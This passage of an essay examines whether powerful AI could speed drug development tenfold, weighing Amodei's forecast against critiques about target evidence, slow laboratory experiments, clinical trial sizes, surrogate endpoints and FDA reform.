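The genetic evidence also supports Lowe's diagnosis. Genetics helps because it provides evidence from people about whether a target matters in a disease, which Lowe says drug companies lack. An AI system could use such evidence more thoroughly than people do, but it would be limited to what has been collected, and for many common diseases genetics offers only weak clues. Even tripling a success rate of one in ten would leave most candidates failing.

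### Are past tools the right comparison?

Amodei could reply more radically that his virtual biologist would also decide what to test, which drug-design software never did. On this view, forty years of disappointing software are weak evidence about powerful AI. A failure by BenevolentAI or Recursion would also be weak evidence, because people still ran those companies and made most of the decisions.

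This explains a good deal of the record, and AstraZeneca's experience fits it. The company reviewed its projects from 2005 to 2010 and found that they kept failing for the same reasons, including poorly supported targets and badly chosen patients. It then required teams to address these problems before moving ahead. By its own figures, published in 2018, the share of its candidates that completed Phase III rose from 4% to 19%. AstraZeneca is only one company, and it started from a low rate, so some of the improvement may be regression to the mean. Still, its results suggest that better decisions can raise success rates a lot without any new scientific instrument.

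However, drug companies have always employed biologists who do the whole job, and success rates did not rise when growing budgets let them hire many more. Amodei's reply therefore also depends on much better biologists succeeding where more biologists did not. That is plausible where people have misread existing evidence, but much less plausible where the evidence does not exist yet, as with a toxic effect that no animal or cell culture shows.

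The reply could also become impossible to disprove, if its defenders can blame every failed AI drug on a tool that was too narrow. They should say in advance what results they expect. Owkin, a French-American AI biotech company, has proposed a standard for what it calls biological superintelligence: more than 50% of drugs entering trials should succeed. R&D World quotes an Owkin scientist saying that the field is not there yet. An improvement that large would be easy to see. If a dozen candidates entered trials and six won approval, the chance of doing at least that well at the old rate of one in ten would be about 1 in 1,800. A smaller improvement would take longer to confirm. For example, distinguishing a true Phase II success rate of 55% from the usual 36% would take around 50 completed programmes.

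A quicker test would use drugs already in trials. Before each year's Phase II results come out, researchers could ask an AI system to predict which drugs will succeed, and compare its forecasts with those of experienced drug developers. If a far more capable system did much better than the developers over several hundred trials, the information needed to choose good drugs was already available and people were using it badly. If it did no better, the missing information can probably be learned only by testing drugs in patients.

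## Would experiments and human trials still set the pace?

### Slow cells and scarce hands

Much of the waiting in biology is for living things to grow. *E. coli*, the bacterium that many laboratories use to copy DNA, divides about every 20 minutes in good conditions, and human cells divide about once a day. McCarty thinks slow experiments are probably the greatest bottleneck in biology, because they limit how many ideas anyone can test. Cost also limits the number of tests. Making the gene for a single human protein costs several hundred dollars, and the price of synthesising DNA fell 200-fold after 2000 but stopped falling around 2020.

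Someone also has to carry out the experiments and notice when they go wrong. McCarty quotes Sam Rodriques, who runs the research organisation FutureHouse, about a project that kept failing. His laboratory took six months to discover that a chemical was leaching out of a rubber gasket and interfering with a reaction. To catch the problem, a robot would have had to notice an oily film that shouldn't have been in the dish.

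Transformer expects robots that can handle wriggling mouse pups to take years, if not decades. Amodei expects a much shorter wait. In February 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that powerful AI would revolutionise robotics, and that the technology would take "another year or two" to spread. Until then, his virtual biologist would rely on human technicians, and running more copies of the AI would not add technicians.

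McCarty suggests that laboratories could speed up experiments by switching to *Vibrio natriegens*, a salt-marsh bacterium that doubles every 9.4 minutes, or by copying genes without using cells. He estimates that this would shorten an experiment by a day or two, which is useful but far from a tenfold speedup. He also suggests making DNA another 100 times cheaper, which would let many more people run experiments.

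He also wants better measurements. Most methods give only a snapshot of a cell, often because they kill it. Newer ones such as Live-seq draw a tiny amount of fluid from a living cell, so researchers can follow its activity over time. He hopes that with enough such data, biologists could build a "virtual cell", a computer model accurate enough to replace many laboratory experiments.

McCarty thinks people could solve these problems without AI, though probably more slowly. His essay is only partly an objection to Amodei, because Amodei also thinks that new measurement tools drive much of biology's progress. They disagree mainly about the order, since McCarty wants better experiments first and Amodei expects AI to invent them.

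### Inventions that wait for other inventions

Some medical inventions had to wait for advances in industries outside medicine. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Medical AI isn’t the bottleneck to medical progress*, argue that nobody could have built an MRI scanner in 1925, however much they spent on medical research. The scanner needs superconducting magnets cooled with liquid helium, very sensitive radio electronics, and computers fast enough to turn the signals into images. Such computers became affordable only in the 1970s. Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin in 1928, but it had little effect on public health until wartime industry learned to grow the mould in huge quantities in the 1940s.

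The three founded Mechanize, a company that builds training environments for AI, and are optimistic about AI. But they expect most of its medical benefits to come from a much larger economy, which would take longer to build than a research programme.

Amodei's best counterexample is CRISPR, which he says biologists could have turned into a gene-editing tool years earlier. He thinks hundreds of similar discoveries could already be made if someone saw the right connection. The history partly supports him. Researchers noticed odd repeated sequences in bacterial DNA in 1987, but it took until 2005 for several groups to report that the stretches between the repeats matched viral DNA. They could see this because databases by then held enough viral sequences to compare. In 2012 researchers showed that they could direct the system to cut DNA at a place they chose.

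A brilliant biologist in 1990 would probably have lacked the data to work this out, but one in 2005 might have done it several years earlier than it happened, in 2012. The first CRISPR medicine, a treatment for sickle cell disease, was not approved until late 2023, and development and trials took up most of those 11 years.

### Delay and throughput

Delay is how long one line of work takes from start to finish, and throughput is how many lines finish each year. Running more lines in parallel raises throughput but does not shorten delay.

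Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, gives a simple formula for delay. If AI makes a fraction *f* of the work *S* times faster, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

1 / (1 − *f* + *f*/*S*).

If AI speeds up 40% of the work 90-fold, the whole job goes only about 1.65 times as fast. Instant discovery would remove about a quarter of the 117 months that a drug takes on average, making the whole process only 1.36 times as fast. A tenfold speedup would require AI to shorten stages that take up at least 90% of the time, including the trials. Duraisamy acknowledges that the formula behind these figures treats the bottlenecks as fixed, and that sufficiently capable AI might change them.

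Amodei's forecast is mainly about throughput, so this formula doesn't refute it. But his deadline also limits how long each drug can take. If trials and approval continue to take 86 months, no drug that enters trials after powerful AI arrives will win approval within 5 years, and a drug would have to enter trials in the first 34 months to win approval within 10. Researchers wouldn't have time to take one generation of drugs through full trials, learn from the results, and then do the same with a better generation. Amodei expects drugs to need "a few tries", so his forecast for new medicines depends on much shorter trials.

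Running more trials at once also has limits, because ten times as many trials of the same size need ten times as many volunteers. Some measurements are even harder to scale up. Jacob Kimmel, who runs the longevity company NewLimit, told Transformer that researchers have no practical way to do so for primate lifespans. Amodei expects each trial to need fewer people, which would make trials much easier to run in parallel.

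### Amodei's case for faster trials

In his 2024 essay, Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. The average cancer drug extends survival by a few months and has serious side effects, so researchers need a huge study to measure the benefit, and regulators face a difficult trade-off. He expects drugs that work very well to go through much faster. His example is the mRNA vaccines for COVID, which he says were approved in nine months and arguably should have taken about two. He suggests that a drug could take about one year from start to finish.

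The nine-month figure is correct for emergency authorisation. Moderna injected its first volunteer in March 2020, and the FDA authorised the vaccine for emergency use that December. Full approval came in January 2022, more than 22 months after the first injection. Two months would also have left almost no time to look for side effects. Even for emergency use, the FDA wanted at least half the volunteers to have two months of follow-up after their final dose, and Moderna's two doses were four weeks apart.

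The pandemic also made the trial unusually quick. COVID was so common that 196 of about 30,000 volunteers fell ill within a few months, 185 of them in the placebo group. An equally effective vaccine against a rare infection would have needed a much longer or larger trial.

Teslo quotes Amodei as saying in the Patel interview that trials might take one year. In Patel's transcript, Amodei says only that trials will go "much faster than we're used to, but not infinitely fast". Patel then says "suppose it takes a year". The mix-up makes little difference to Teslo's criticism, because Amodei had already given the one-year figure in his essay.

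### How much larger effects would help

A standard formula lets us check Amodei's claim for trials that count events, such as fractures or heart attacks. If half the patients get the drug and half get a placebo, the number of events the trial must observe is about

4 × (1.960 + 1.282)² / (ln *h*)²,

where *h* is the event rate on the drug divided by the rate on placebo. The 1.960 comes from the usual 5% threshold for two-sided statistical significance. The 1.282 gives the trial 90% power, meaning a 90% chance of detecting the effect if it is real.

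Suppose 2% of untreated patients have an event each year. The required number of patient-years is the required number of events divided by the average event rate across the two groups. One patient-year is one person followed for a year.

| Reduction in event rate | Events needed | Patient-years needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 844 | 47,000 |
| 50% | 88 | 5,800 |
| 80% | 17 | 1,400 |

The last row is rough, because the formula is less accurate with so few events. But Amodei is clearly right that large effects help a lot. A drug that halves the event rate needs about an eighth as many patient-years as one that cuts it by a fifth. The company could test the stronger drug in 5,800 people for one year, while the weaker drug would need 9,400 people for five years.

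Enrolling more patients in a trial cannot make a drug act sooner. If a treatment prevents heart attacks only after three years of use, the trial has to last more than three years.

Trials must also be large enough to detect side effects. If a side effect occurs in 1 person in 1,000, a trial must give the drug to about 3,000 people to have a 95% chance of at least one case. A one-year trial of the drug in the last row would give it to only 700 people, so the chance would be about 50%. For very effective drugs, the need to find side effects may therefore determine the size of the trial. A side effect that takes three years to appear would not show up in a one-year trial of any size.

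Lenacapavir, an injection that prevents HIV, is a real example of a highly effective drug that still took years to test and approve. McCarty notes that it was "100 percent protective" in a Phase III trial of 5,300 women in South Africa and Uganda. The trial began in 2021, but the FDA did not approve the injection for prevention until June 2025.

### Teslo's reply

Teslo argues that Amodei confuses a trial's chance of success with its speed. Even if a company is nearly certain that a drug works, it still has to recruit patients at many sites, ship the drug to hospitals, satisfy regulators and wait for the results.

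Her main example is osteoporosis, which weakens the bones of many women after menopause. Researchers have an excellent animal model for it, a rat without ovaries, which loses bone in much the same way and whose response to drugs predicts how people will respond. Phase III trials in osteoporosis succeed 83.7% of the time, against the usual 58% or so. But fractures are fairly rare and unpredictable, so a trial typically needs 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years and costs $500 million to $1 billion. Investors have mostly lost interest, and only two candidates remain in late-stage development.

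This is strong evidence that better prediction doesn't by itself make trials shorter. It is weaker evidence against Amodei, whose argument depends mostly on effect size. A good rat model can show that a drug will probably prevent some fractures, but it doesn't make the drug prevent more. Teslo's figures work out at 30,000 to 80,000 patient-years per trial, a range that includes the table's 47,000 for a 20% reduction. A drug that halved the fracture rate compared with existing treatment could need a far smaller trial, but such a drug is hard to find because existing treatments already work fairly well.

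Teslo expects that if AI improves drugs while trials remain slow, companies will concentrate on diseases with quick results, such as cancer, and neglect ageing. She cites a 2015 study that compared blood cancers, where the FDA usually accepts early markers of success, with solid tumours, where it does so about half the time. Blood cancers attracted 112% more private research investment. The study also estimated that bringing a treatment to market one year sooner raises investment by 7% to 23%. Amodei also recognises that ageing is a difficult case. He wrote in 2024 that drugs against it would particularly need better laboratory models, because ageing takes decades.

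### Measuring something sooner

Both want more surrogate endpoints, which are markers that researchers can measure early in place of the outcome that matters to patients. An osteoporosis trial, for example, could measure bone density instead of waiting for fractures. Teslo thinks AI could help find such markers, but she doubts that a lack of intelligence is the main obstacle. She describes a 12-year effort to get bone density accepted for these trials. The data were scattered among companies, nobody had much reason to pay for work that would benefit every competitor, and the FDA's process was long and opaque.

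Surrogates can also be wrong. Riggs and colleagues reported in 1990 that sodium fluoride raised bone density in the spine by 35%, but the women who took it had more fractures outside the spine than those on placebo. A larger increase in bone density would not have made the drug any better. The only way to tell whether a surrogate is reliable is to compare it with patients' eventual outcomes, ideally across several kinds of drug.

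In his June 2026 essay, Amodei also proposes using AI to predict toxicity, choose doses and simulate how drugs move through the body. He suggests synthetic control arms as well, in which data on earlier patients replace some or all of the untreated group. This could nearly halve the number of people a trial has to recruit, but the earlier patients may have been healthier or sicker than the new ones. An error of 20% in the expected event rate could hide or mimic a 20% benefit, but it would matter much less for a drug that cut events by 80%. Synthetic controls therefore make most sense for the very effective drugs that Amodei expects.

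In Cremieux's *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*, an anonymous biologist replies that drug companies already know about synthetic controls and have good reasons to prefer randomised ones. The biologist also thinks companies already choose doses carefully, since a Phase III trial costs so much. Mechanize sponsored the post, which also quotes the company's founders at length.

### Whether AI could find faster evidence

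Teslo thinks AI will not be able to predict with near certainty which drugs work until it has much more data from people. Most AI systems for drug development are trained mainly on data from cells and animals, and the best source of human data is small early trials. Better AI therefore requires more trials, which take time.

In a comment on the site of her publisher, Asimov Press, one reader replied that she was thinking of the wrong kind of AI. A system as capable as the best researchers might invent faster ways to get evidence, such as very accurate simulations or organs grown from a patient's own cells. If these methods produced results 100 times faster than trials and were 99% reliable, the reader suggested, the trials might take only a couple of years. And if every patient with a chronic disease became healthy within months, few people would insist on a 15-year study.

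This is a fair criticism of arguments that treat today's methods as permanent. But a regulator would first have to know that the simulation was 99% reliable. Being 95% confident of that would take about 300 correct predictions in a row of real patients' outcomes. Results from past trials could supply many of these, if the AI had not already learned the answers in training. Those results would be least useful for new kinds of drug and for diseases that nobody has treated successfully. The reader's second point is more convincing for an obvious cure than for prevention, because a healthy person who takes a drug to avoid Alzheimer's disease looks the same after a few months whether or not the drug works.

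In the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI Can Invent Drugs Faster. It Still Has to Prove They Work*, law professor Wendy Netter Epstein and drug developer Sarfaraz Niazi offer a sensible way to handle these differences. They want regulators to state what uncertainty each required test is meant to resolve and to accept any reliable method that resolves it. Laboratory analysis may make another efficacy trial unnecessary for a close copy of an existing biologic, but they would still require a real trial for an Alzheimer's drug with an untested mechanism.

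### What regulators have changed

Amodei warned in June 2026 that without reform, AI would "simply jam or overload" the approval system with new drugs. Teslo's priority is faster early trials. She recommends Australia's system, in which an ethics committee approves most early trials and the company only has to notify the regulator. Industry leaders told her informally that sites there can start giving drugs to patients in about half the time it takes in the United States, where the FDA must also review the application.

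The American government has taken some steps in this direction. The FDA's *Accelerating and Modernizing Early and Late-Stage Clinical Development* (2026) describes the agency's part in Operation TrialBlazer, a government programme to speed up trials. Some companies had been submitting more manufacturing data than a first human trial requires, and the FDA estimates that clearer rules could save them 6 to 12 months. That would be 5% to 10% of the 117-month average.

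In September, the FDA (2026) opened applications for a pilot that pairs companies with research institutions and lets the agency review parts of a trial application as they become ready. The agency acknowledges that China and Australia complete first human trials much faster. Unlike the Australian system, the pilot still requires the regulator's review before a trial can start.

Progress on AI itself has been slower. In April 2026 the FDA asked for comments on a proposed pilot, in *AI-Enabled Optimization of Early-Phase Clinical Trials Pilot Program; Request for Information* (2026). The pilot's aims include better safety monitoring and dose selection, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy, which represents small businesses within the US government. The FDA (2026) extended the comment period in May. Companies and academics responded by asking the agency to clarify its goals for the pilot,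 Al-Faruque (2026) reported in *FDA asked to clarify AI pilot objectives for early-phase clinical trials*.

The FDA is also trying out real-time reporting in two cancer trials, a Phase II trial in a type of lymphoma and an early trial in lung cancer, according to Mondaq's *FDA makes moves to modernize drug development clinical trial paradigm*. The agency will see results as they come in, which could shorten the gaps between phases and help it stop a bad trial sooner. But it will still have to wait to see how long the patients' tumours stay under control.
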